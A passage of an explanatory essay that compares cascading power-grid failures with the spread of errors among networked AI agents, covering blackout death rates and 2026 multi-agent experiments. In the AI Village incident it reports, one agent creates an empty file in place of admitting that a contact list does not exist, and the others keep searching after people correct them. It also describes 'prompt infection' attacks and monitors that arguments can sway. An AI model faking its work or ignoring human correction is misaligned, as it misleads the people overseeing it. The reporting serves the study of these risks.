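Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, kept the European grid's lines as they are and changed the power plants. They used a planning model to find the cheapest mix of generation and storage under each of several limits on carbon emissions, from 58% of the 1990 level (close to today's) down to zero. The model represented the grid with 600 nodes and scheduled the plants in three-hour steps over a year so that losing any single line would overload nothing.

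The researchers then removed every possible pair of lines at every time step, about 1.1 billion cases for each emissions limit. They removed any line that became overloaded, and repeated this until the overloads stopped or the grid split. For each separated part, they calculated how fast the frequency would change:

rate = 50 × ΔP / (2E)

where ΔP is the gap between supply and demand and E is the energy in the rotating machines. They counted a part as completely blacked out if the rate was above 1 Hz per second.

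In 2006 the western island was 8.94 GW short, and its frequency fell by 1 Hz in eight seconds, or about 0.13 Hz per second. If its machines had provided only 200 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, the same shortfall would have made the frequency fall at 1.1 Hz per second, and the model would have counted the whole island as lost.

In the simulations, the whole grid's lowest rotational energy of the year fell from 367 gigawatt-seconds in the reference case to 180 at zero emissions. Power also travelled further, from windy and sunny regions to the cities. As a result, blackouts after a double failure became about ten times as common. Those that cut off more than 80% of demand became about a hundred times as common but remained rare.

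Losses between 20% and 80% were unusual in every scenario. When a grid breaks in two, one side's surplus is about as large as the other side's shortage, and the smaller side usually has less inertia to absorb the imbalance. An imbalance big enough to bring down the larger side will therefore usually bring down the smaller one too. In low-emission scenarios, a break at the Italian border can bring down both sides if the rest of Europe suddenly loses a large supply of Italian solar power.

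These odds apply only when two lines have already failed together, and Titz and colleagues do not estimate how often that happens. The 1 Hz rule is also crude. It would have classed northern India as safe on 30 July 2012, when frequency fell by only about 0.3 Hz per second, yet the region blacked out because load shedding failed. On the other hand, the study assumes that nobody adds lines or inertia as the plants change, which is unlikely over such a long transition.

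Adding transmission lines and adding inertia both look affordable. With emissions at 20% of their 1990 level, twelve additional 380-kV lines would bring the risk of near-total blackouts back to the reference level for about €0.14 billion a year. At zero emissions, returning to that level would cost less than €2.5 billion a year with new lines, or about €1.1 billion a year with more than 1,000 gigawatt-seconds of added inertia.

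The new lines reduce the risk only if operators hold their capacity in reserve. If traders use that capacity, power travels further and the imbalance after the grid splits can be larger. Current rules generally favour using all available capacity, so the study's remedy would require changing how the market works as well as building the lines.

### Is a larger grid the more dangerous one?

The size of the European grid, and so of its largest possible blackout, was practically the same in all these scenarios, yet near-total blackouts were a hundred times more likely in the last than in the first. Size alone therefore can't determine how likely the worst failures are. Spare line capacity and inertia also matter a great deal, and engineers can add both to a grid of any size. Some of that work consists of building more interconnection, which is the opposite of what premise 3 would suggest.

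The best evidence that joining grids makes the worst failures larger is the power-law tail that appeared in OPA when the connected grid reached 800 to 1,600 nodes. This supports a weaker claim, that a larger share of a grid's blackouts are very large as the grid grows. Whether that makes joining grids harmful overall depends on how steeply the harm rises with blackout size. If a blackout twice as large does only twice the harm, the OPA results support the larger grid.

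## How many people die when the power fails

The number of deaths in a blackout depends on how many people lose power and how much the loss raises each person's risk of dying. Megawatts measure only the first. This added risk has varied widely between blackouts, and it helps determine whether a blackout twice as large does twice the harm or more.

Officials usually count the deaths that death certificates and other records link to the blackout. This misses a fatal heart attack on a dark staircase if nobody recorded that the victim was climbing the stairs because the power was out. Researchers can instead estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths in a period minus the number expected without a blackout. This estimate includes indirect deaths, but it is also affected by anything else unusual that happened on the same days. After a short blackout, the excess may be no larger than normal daily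 variation.

### New York City in 2003

Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. They fitted a model to daily deaths there from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends, and added a term for the two days of the blackout. On those days, deaths from accidents were 122% above the expected number (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%), and deaths from disease were 25% above it (12% to 41%).

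A later review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, gives the overall increase in deaths as 28%. For a 122% rise in accidental deaths and a 25% rise in deaths from disease to produce that figure, accidents must make up only about 3% of expected deaths. Disease therefore caused roughly seven in eight of the extra deaths, and a count of accidents would have missed them.

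Anderson and Bell found that deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. Some of the victims might have died within days anyway, but if all of them would have, deaths should have dropped below normal afterwards.

It is less clear what killed these people. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* suggests possible causes, including the loss of air conditioning on a day above 32°C, medical equipment that people could not charge, and the strain of doing without lifts and the subway. Someone uses electric medical equipment in 7.6% of the city's households. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening.

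### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The evidence on deaths in the 2025 blackout is weaker, although the area studied had far more people. Officials reported eight deaths, half from fires or from generator and heater fumes.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's monitoring system for daily deaths, which covers 94% of the population. The system recorded 3,630 deaths from 28 to 30 April, 147 more than the expected 3,483. The interval for this excess runs from −35 to 330, so it could be chance. The paper also compared the excess with those in 161 other three-day periods at the same time of year, without a blackout, and 11 of them (about 7%) had a larger one.

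Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, got a somewhat firmer result. They trained three models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, chose the one that best predicted early 2025, and used it to predict deaths in the week of the blackout. In Spain they found 167 extra deaths over the same three days, with an interval from 28 to 300, and women over 84 accounted for 98 of them. In Portugal they found 6, with an interval from −65 to 73. Over the full week the Spanish excess fell to 72, with an interval that easily includes zero. They think some very frail people may have died a few days early, though the longer period also adds random variation.

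These two analyses cover the same Spanish deaths, so they are not independent. The second model also shows 28 fewer deaths than expected among Portuguese people over 84 on the day of the blackout, again with an interval that excludes zero. The blackout can hardly have saved their lives, so chance or a flaw in the model can evidently produce such a result. The blackout probably killed more people than the official eight, but the total is unlikely to be much above 300.

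### India in 2012

No sound estimate of deaths seems to exist for India's blackouts. Asia Society's *Why India Has Experienced the World's Largest Power Blackout* mentions "no reported casualties", and an Associated Press story in the Press Herald describes hospitals switching to diesel generators and hundreds of coal miners trapped underground. Neither is evidence that nobody died. If the blackouts had caused extra deaths at the Spanish rate among the roughly 300 million people who lost power, about 1,000 more people would have died, mostly from ordinary diseases, and reporters could not have noticed.

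Never having electricity may be much more harmful than losing it for a day. *The burden of premature adult mortality* compares Indian districts in 2014 and associates poor access to electricity with about 444,000 premature adult deaths. But districts with poor access also tend to be deprived in other ways, so the comparison can't show how many of those deaths electricity would have prevented.

### Ordered cuts in Texas in 2021

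The Texas grid did not collapse in February 2021, but more people probably died than in the New York or Spain blackouts. Extreme cold disabled power plants and the gas supply that many of them relied on. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by NERC and the US energy regulator FERC, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand. To keep the rest of the grid running, its operator, ERCOT, ordered local companies to cut off customers. The cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. Fallen lines cut off more people.

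The grid came closest to collapse early on 15 February:

| Time | Frequency (Hz) | Cuts ordered so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 01:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 01:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 01:54 | 59.304 | more than 5,000 |
| Shortly after 02:00 | back to normal | 10,500 |

Relays on many generators start a nine-minute timer when the frequency falls below 59.4 Hz. The frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If the timers had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running, would have disconnected.

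That could have blacked out the whole grid, but automatic load shedding remained as one more defence. In Texas it starts at 59.3 Hz, only 0.004 Hz below the lowest frequency reached. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), it was set to disconnect a quarter of peak demand, which might have roughly offset the lost generation. India's experience shows that load shedding might also have failed.

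Most of the deaths came from cold inside and outside people's homes. The state's final count was 246, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). Insurance Journal (2022) gives the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by missed dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

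BuzzFeed News (2021) instead modeled excess deaths using weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, leaving out deaths from COVID-19. It estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week, and officials could easily have missed those.

Both figures include people whom the storm would have killed even with the power on, such as those who died on the roads. Neighbouring states had the same storm without such long outages, and HPPR, a public radio station, reports that BuzzFeed's analysis found no spike in deaths there. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* finds that mortality in the 231 Texas homes that reported losing power or water was 0.13 percentage points higher than in the state's other homes (interval 0.03 to 0.23). The outages probably caused much of the excess,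 though nobody has measured the share.

The Texas grid is also much smaller than the interconnection next to it, and it had worse outages. The Southwest Power Pool, a neighbouring operator in the Eastern Interconnection, had about 20,000 MW of generation out for four days but never cut off more than 2,718 MW of demand, and only for a few hours in total. It and MISO could import nearly 13,000 MW from the east, where the weather was milder. Texas could import at most 1,220 MW, over direct-current links. A stronger connection would have helped Texas, but FERC and NERC point out that its neighbours would then have been able to import less.

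### Deaths per million people

The number of people who lost power in Texas is uncertain. FERC and NERC put it at more than 4.5 million, but they may have counted electricity accounts, many of which serve a whole household. At the worst point, the ordered cuts alone amounted to 29% of record demand in a state of about 29 million people. The World Socialist Web Site (2021), a political outlet and not a strong source, reports that outages affected 69% of Texans, or about 20 million. The table uses both the 4.5 million and the 20 million figures.

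| Event | Excess deaths | People affected (millions) | Deaths per million | Longest outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 167 (28 to 300) | 48.6 | 3.4 (0.6 to 6.2) | 17 to 22 hours |
| New York City, 2003 | about 90 | 8 | 11 | just over a day |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 (426 to 978) | 20 | 35 (21 to 49) | four days |
| Texas, 2021, lower count of people | 702 (426 to 978) | 4.5 | 156 (95 to 217) | four days |

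The Spanish population figure comes from *Blackout in Spain* and includes the islands, which kept their power, so the true rate is slightly higher. The last customers got their power back around 17 hours after the collapse according to UKERC, or about 22 hours after it according to Konstantinoudis and Riou.

The death rate in Texas was at least ten times the rate in Spain. At the Spanish rate, there would have been about 70 extra deaths among 20 million Texans instead of 702. Spain had mild weather and most people had power again by the next morning, while some Texans spent days in unheated homes. Texas had both the worst weather and the longest outages, so these three events can't show how much each contributed.

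Heat can be dangerous too. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that in Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, losing power was associated with about 25% more deaths within a week and 10% more within a month.

These numbers are no evidence that deaths rise faster than the number of people cut off, since the event that cut off the most people had the lowest death rate. But three events with such different weather are a poor test, and a larger blackout in the same weather might still last longer.

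### Why most blackouts end within days

Blackouts have usually been short because relays disconnect equipment before it is damaged. A generator that stays connected at too low a frequency may break, so its relay trips it first. The trips that spread a cascade therefore also leave the grid mostly intact, so operators can restart it.

If neighbouring grids can't supply power, they have to begin with the few plants capable of a black start. A restart goes roughly like this:

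1. A black-start unit starts on its own stored fuel, water or batteries.
2. Operators energise a line from it to a larger plant, which uses the power to run its pumps and controls.
3. They reconnect customers a few at a time, to give the plants enough demand to stay stable.
4. They match the frequencies of neighbouring islands and join them.

The third step is slow because a small island has very little inertia. Suppose an island has one 100 MW generator that stores 0.4 gigawatt-seconds, the same amount per megawatt as the machines in the earlier 30,000 MW example. Connecting a district that draws 10 MW would lower the frequency to about 59.2 Hz within a second if the governor had not yet responded. On the 30,000 MW grid, the same district would lower the frequency by less than 0.003 Hz.

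Full power can take longer to return. After the 2003 blackout, parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

### What could make a blackout last for weeks

Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, said that a collapse in 2021 could have left Texas with blackouts for months (The Texas Tribune, 2021). He later told ERCOT's board that a restart could take weeks or longer (Texas Public Radio, *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down*, 2021). *Texas Energy Grid Was Within Minutes of Collapse* (Goddard, 2021) quotes a similar warning from The Wall Street Journal that also relies on ERCOT's own estimate. ERCOT had a reason to stress how bad the alternative was, because it had just cut off power to millions of people, but there were also real grounds for concern.

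One concern was restarting the grid. Texas had 28 black-start units, all fuelled mainly by natural gas, and 82% of them had an outage or produced less than they should have at some point in the storm, according to *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. A later FERC and NERC study, *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), examined how these units would cope in extreme cold. Utility Dive quotes its warning that the gas supply might be "severely stressed or completely unavailable" during a restart.

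Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and most of those FERC surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect from load shedding. Some of the power cuts that saved the grid therefore also reduced the fuel supply to its power stations. FERC could not tell how large this effect was, but it was not the main cause of the fuel shortage, because 60% of the gas-fired power stations that ran short of fuel had already had trouble by 14 February, before any ordered cuts.

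Water supplies can fail too. More than 14 million people in Texas were told to boil their water because pipes had burst and pressure had dropped. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps. Operators need telephones and radio to coordinate each step of the restart with distant plants, and in 2025 some of these links failed within hours.

Physical damage could prolong a blackout further, because large transformers take so long to replace. According to Newser, ERCOT feared burning equipment and wrecked substations. Relays exist to prevent such damage, so it would happen only if a cascade overwhelmed them or an attacker destroyed the equipment directly. The grids that collapsed in 2003, 2012 and 2025 were running again within days, which suggests that few of their large transformers were beyond use.

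The evidence on deaths in outages of several weeks is poor. Hurricane Maria caused long outages in Puerto Rico in 2017. BuzzFeed estimated 961 excess deaths there in about six weeks, and The New York Times estimated 1,052 over nearly the same period. In a population of about 3.3 million, that is around 300 deaths per million. The outages did not cause all of these deaths, because the hurricane also destroyed homes and blocked roads. The estimates also don't cover the whole outage, since many people were still without power when the six weeks ended. NDTV lists a winter blackout of nearly two weeks that affected about 4 million people in China in 2008, but gives no death toll.

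### What the death rates imply for a whole interconnection

Continental Europe's grid supplied about 450 million people in 2006. If all of them lost power, these rates would give the following deaths:

| Death rate taken from | Deaths per million | Deaths among 450 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 3.4 | 1,500 |
| New York City, 2003 | 11 | 5,000 |
| Texas, 2021 | 35 to 156 | 16,000 to 70,000 |
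| Puerto Rico, first six weeks | about 300 | about 135,000 |

Even the death toll in the last row is 0.03% of the population. A short blackout in mild weather would kill relatively few people even if it spread as far as it could, so the number of people who lose power is a poor guide to the number who die. For the toll to be much higher, something would have to keep the power off and also stop water, heating or medical care for a long time.

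The calculation uses the same death rate for blackouts of every size, which may be wrong for long outages. Puerto Rico could receive supplies and repair crews from places that still had power. If a whole continent lost power for weeks, which has never happened, much less help would be available, and the death rate could be well above 300 per million.

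## What experiments show about errors spreading between AI agents

The fourth premise of the argument, that networks of AI systems can fail as grids do, is true only if an error in one AI agent makes an error in the next more likely. Several groups measured this in 2026 and got results that seem to conflict. In one experiment, errors shrank as answers passed from agent to agent, while in another, a single false notice spread through almost every team it entered.

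### What passes between agents

The agents in these experiments are large language models, which read and write text. Each model runs in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through software, looks at the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes several ways to link such agents. One agent may call another through a fixed software interface, send it a message in ordinary language, or read and write the same files. Agents that share files can affect each other without exchanging messages. Often one agent's output is the next one's input, as when one writes a plan, another writes code from it and a third reviews the code.

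Any of these links can carry a false claim, a misread instruction, a wrong guess about what another agent has already done, or private data that the recipient should not see. The load of a failed power line is divided among other lines, but if one agent sends a false claim to ten others, each receives the whole claim, though each can also reject it.

### A propagation rate for agents

For agents, the closest equivalent of a grid's λ is the average number of other agents that take up an error directly from one agent that holds it. Measuring this requires a definition of taking up an error. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim and rejects it.

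Their model of the spread has two rates. In each round of messages, an agent that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. It also has a chance δ of dropping the claim, for example because it notices the mistake. If k agents read its output, it converts about βk of them per round at the start, and it holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average. This gives

λ = βk / δ

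Suppose β is 0.1, k is 3 and δ is 0.2 (all invented values). Then λ is 1.5, and a claim held by one agent tends to spread. If better checking raises δ to 0.4, λ falls to 0.75 and the claim usually dies out, as in a branching process.

In most teams, some agents have more readers than others. Xie and colleagues therefore replace k with ρ, the spectral radius of the matrix that records who reads whom. For five agents who all read one another, ρ is 4. For one central agent that exchanges messages with four others, it is 2. A claim that starts small grows if

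βρ > δ

This λ is less exact than the one for a grid, because a line that trips usually stays out for the rest of the cascade, while an agent can drop a false claim and pick it up again, and the formula counts it both times. The formula is also of little use for teams in which messages go only one way. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ is zero because nothing comes back to an earlier agent. The condition for growth then never holds, but a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

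### Errors that shrank along a chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models make on their own. They asked about ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered, and each later agent received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B.

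The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for hallucination (plausible-sounding content that is false or unsupported). The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

They also matched claims from one answer to the next:

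| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Still wrong, but less so | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Still wrong to the same degree | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True, but then distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The three rows of claims that stayed wrong add up to 52% at the first step and 44% at the second, so λ in these chains was roughly 0.5. It could hardly have been above 1, because only one agent read each answer directly. If three agents had read each answer and each had kept errors at the same rate, λ would have been about 1.5, so errors that die out in a chain may still spread in a denser network.

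Part of the improvement came from making fewer claims, since deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score whether or not the claim was true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the chains of three. A single model that could look up documents had a worse hallucination score (0.352) but better accuracy (0.815).

A more serious problem is that the models seem to have always worked in the same order. GPT-5.3's overall average is exactly midway between the two first-agent scores, and LLaMA's equals the final score in chains of three, so GPT-5.3 evidently wrote every first answer and LLaMA every third. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore mixes the effect of revision with the effect of changing models.

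A separate test of six different orders helps to separate these effects. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. The same model did about a fifth better when it had other answers to revise, so the damping is probably real but smaller than the headline figure of more than a third. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains of five and seven agents and runs with deliberately inserted errors, but they report no results for them, so it is unclear whether errors keep shrinking in longer chains.

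### A false notice that took over the team

Xie and colleagues tracked a single false claim. They built teams of three or four agents with six widely used software frameworks. In each team, the standing instructions of the agent that began the work included an outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent adopted the claim in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain.

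The arrangement of the team affected how fast the notice spread more than it affected the outcome. In chains, the notice advanced one agent at a time. In teams with a central coordinator, adoption jumped as soon as the coordinator passed the notice on. Where every agent read every message, the notice reached the whole team within three messages. Some teams had an agent to review the work, but this did not reliably stop the notice.

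In the two frameworks with a coordinator, CrewAI and LangGraph, a false claim planted with the coordinator infected 100% of the team. A false claim planted with an ordinary worker reached 16% of the team in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because it could spread only if the coordinator accepted it.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers ran a simpler test with teams of five, tracking a meaningless codeword over five rounds. They repeated it 20 times for each arrangement:

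| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Coordinator and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The codeword reached 92% of the chain even though ρ is zero there, so the growth condition would have been a poor warning of the spread. The tiny values of δ should also be interpreted cautiously, because a codeword is neither true nor false and agents have no reason to reject it. The test therefore measures how readily agents copy text more than how readily they believe it.

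### Checking each claim on the way

The remedy that Xie and colleagues tested sits between the agents and leaves the team's structure alone. It works on each message in four steps:

1. Software splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through.
3. Claims that contradict the record go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence, and the sender has to rewrite them.
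4. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts go through with a warning label, or to a fuller check against outside evidence.

The researchers compared three versions of the last step with a method in which agents simply reviewed their own output. The tests included false claims written to look credible. Cost appears here in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

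| Method | Final results free of the false claim | Tokens per usable, clean result | Seconds per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Label all uncertain claims | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Check uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Check all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

Checking everything uses nearly twice as many tokens as checking only the central agents, and improves the result by one percentage point. The remedy barely worked without the power to block claims by holding them back or returning them. Only 3% of results then stayed clean, compared with 2% with no remedy.

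In a team with a coordinator, the version of the remedy that used the fewest resources lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted the claim from 80% to 18%. The growth condition still held because the fitted δ was zero. Under the model, the claim would keep spreading if the team worked long enough, so the remedy seems to have slowed the spread enough for the job to finish before the claim reached more agents. The checker also used a knowledge base that the researchers built for the tests, and an organisation may have nothing as complete for its own work.

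### Predicting the spread from single agents

A team's susceptibility would be easier to manage if engineers could work it out from tests on each member. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a way to do this. They run the same question twice, once as normal and once with an error inserted, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. If the input changes by x, they model the change in the output as

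y = M·x

where M describes how strongly the agent responds. In the simplest case M is a single number. Three agents in a chain with an M of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 pass on 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, of the original change. Where an error can reach the final answer by several routes, the method adds up the contributions of all of them. The full version tracks four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and irrelevance, so M is a four-by-four table that allows one kind to turn into another.

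Yu and colleagues tested this on three sizes of the Qwen model and six team structures, such as chains, debates and voting. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that related the starting error directly to the final one and ignored the agents in between. The new method had a much smaller advantage in predicting the amount of spread, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler method. It can identify which teams are more susceptible but not how far a given error will spread. A language model scored all the changes, and the researchers acknowledge that their later check of such scoring does not validate the scores used for these predictions.

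The researchers also used the method to find faults. When they disabled a selected agent's role, the team's accuracy dropped to 17%. Restoring only the agent the method identified raised accuracy to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%.

In their tests on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, an error in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same kind of error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The second case is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade, since the agents receive the error directly and not from each other. More capable models were not less vulnerable to shared errors. The largest of the three models was the most accurate on questions without errors, but teams of agents using it lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was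 wrong.

### Why some errors fade and others take over

The shape of the network can't be the main reason Jamshidi and colleagues' result differs from Xie and colleagues', because both groups tested chains. Errors shrank in one set of chains, while the false notice reached 89% to 100% of the agents in the other.

A better explanation is what the next agent could check. All the models that Jamshidi and colleagues used have learned a good deal about photosynthesis, so a later agent can often recognise a mistake about it. The later agents also saw the original request and were asked to produce a better answer. But an agent that reads a notice saying its team's data source has moved can't check this from general knowledge. It has little to compare the notice with, and its work may depend on using the right source.

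Results within each study support the same conclusion. Hallucination scores averaged 0.27 for photosynthesis and DNA but 0.49 for black holes, where Jamshidi and colleagues think the facts are harder to verify. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim in an ordinary message instead of the standing instructions, it reached the final result in almost no runs in most settings, but in 47% of runs in one. The same frameworks therefore either contained a false claim or spread it to every agent, depending largely on how it was introduced. The two tests also used different tasks and measures, so they don't isolate the effect of the standing instructions.

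The two groups also measured different things. The average error across all the claims in an answer can fall while one false claim survives and later causes trouble. In Jamshidi and colleagues' table, 6% to 9% of the claims got worse at each step even as the average improved. A team could correct most of its mistakes and still adopt one that nobody was able to check.

Adding agents does not guarantee that errors get corrected, even when the agents work in a chain. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that experiment, a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

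### Agents at work in organisations

Teams of agents like those in the experiments were still unusual in business in mid-2026, according to the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. Coding tools were an exception, because in them a lead agent hands parts of a job to several others. Agents that dealt with customers mostly worked one at a time, and each passed on the original request in full, so errors had little chance to build up. But agents working for different employees could still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars or code.

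Reid and colleagues identify four conditions inside an organisation that make a cascade of errors or a false consensus more likely:

| Condition | Why it helps an error spread |
|---|---|
| Agents hand over work in free text | A wrong output has more ways to look valid |
| Nobody checks the result against the original task | Each agent checks only its own part |
| The agents share a model or instructions | They tend to miss the same mistakes |
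| Models tend to agree with what they read | A claim gains weight each time an agent repeats it |

Their main proposal is to replace free text with fixed forms. In one of their examples, an employee asks for a trip to Sydney without saying where it starts. An agent that receives the request as prose assumes the employee is leaving from the head office and books a flight from the wrong airport. If the request is a form, the departure field is empty, and the agent stops to ask.

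More can go wrong when the agents belong to different organisations. Two companies may define a word like "deadline" differently, so that each agent acts correctly by its own company's definition. Neither company can inspect the other's agent or see the whole path of an error, and neither can cancel a mistaken order alone once the other has acted on it. Agents can also disturb each other without communicating. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest seller at once, that seller may raise its price, causing them all to switch again.

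This framework draws on published research and interviews, and does not measure how much each condition contributes. Data from real deployments is scarce. Public databases mostly record harms that have already made the news, and companies have reasons not to disclose failures they catch themselves.

One well-described case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. It asked another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent more than eight hours each over four days searching for it, although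 people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

In this incident, the error spread even though the agents ran on different models and had many chances to find that the file was empty. This shows that an error can spread through a shared file, where a checker that reads only messages would miss it. A single incident with models from 2025 can't show how often this happens.

### How far an error could go in a larger network

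Jamshidi and colleagues tested chains of at most three agents, and Xie and colleagues tested teams of at most five. An error in these experiments could reach five agents at most, which is too narrow a range to measure a tail exponent or show how often very large failures happen. When a false claim reaches every agent, nobody can tell whether in a larger system it would have stopped at ten agents or spread to ten thousand.

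In Xie and colleagues' model, if every agent reads every other, ρ is one less than the number of agents, so a claim spreads faster in a larger group if β stays constant. But β fell from 0.92 in the chain, where each agent read one colleague, to 0.37 where each read four, perhaps because a single message counts for less among several. If β keeps falling in proportion as groups grow, λ might hardly rise. Finding out would require running the same test on groups of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.

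The experiments also don't show how often cascades begin, because Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose, which is a sensible way to study how errors spread. Engineers could estimate how often large blackouts happen because utilities had recorded thousands of ordinary line failures, most of which did not spread. A similar estimate for AI agents would need records of the small errors that other agents caught, but companies have the least reason to report those errors.

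## Where the comparison between grids and networked AI holds and where it fails

No one has yet tested how errors spread among thousands of agents, so premise 4 depends on whether networks of AI systems share the features that let grid failures grow.

| Feature | Power grid | AI agents | Large failures among agents, compared with a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Power, which must go somewhere when a line trips | Claims and instructions, which an agent can copy or drop | Less likely if agents can check them, more likely if not |
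| Speed | Seconds, once the fast phase begins | Seconds to days | Less likely, if people use the extra time |
| Protective devices | Disconnecting a line loads the others | Stopping an agent does not pass on its errors | Less likely |
| Outer edge | The interconnection | No fixed edge | More likely |
| Restart | Most equipment is undamaged | Easy within one organisation, hard across several | More likely to do lasting harm |

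### What flows, and whether it has to go somewhere

When a power line fails, its load has to shift to other lines, whereas an agent can drop a false claim. But if no agent notices that the claim is false, it doesn't weaken as it spreads and may reach the thousandth agent unchanged.

Attackers can exploit this. Reid and colleagues describe "prompt infection", in which planted text instructs each agent that reads it to pass the same text on. They also cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours. That count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. Someone who writes such text is trying to make the propagation rate λ as high as possible, while grid engineers try to keep it low.

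The computing work behind AI resembles electricity more than the messages do. Suppose three AI providers each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each would need to run at 105%. To survive the loss, all three would have to stay below 67%, which is the N-1 criterion applied to computers. Programs also tend to resend failed requests, so demand can rise during an outage.

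Something like this happened at Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, on 20 October 2025. According to Amazon, two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and left an empty address record for a database service in Northern Virginia that many other services depended on. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect them all, but fell so far behind that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue. Engineers had to slow the incoming work and restart parts of the system. Customers could not start new virtual servers normally until about 14 hours after the outage began.

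The Amazon outage began when many services lost a component they shared. It lasted longer because of a self-reinforcing overload, which is the only part of the outage that resembles a grid cascade.

### Speed and protection

Agents can exchange messages within seconds, but their operators can slow them down by pausing them or limiting how many actions each may take in an hour. The only immediate consequence is unfinished work. Nobody can pause a power grid, because customers draw power every second.

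More time helps only if people can use it. In the AI Village, people kept telling the agents that o3's contact list wasn't real, and the agents went on searching for it.

Cutting off a suspect agent is also safer than tripping a line. The other agents may have to take over its tasks, but they don't take on its mistakes. A false alarm therefore does less harm, so operators can set the protection to act early. However, the protection is often another AI model that reads the agents' output, and arguments can sway such a model. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

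### The edge and the restart

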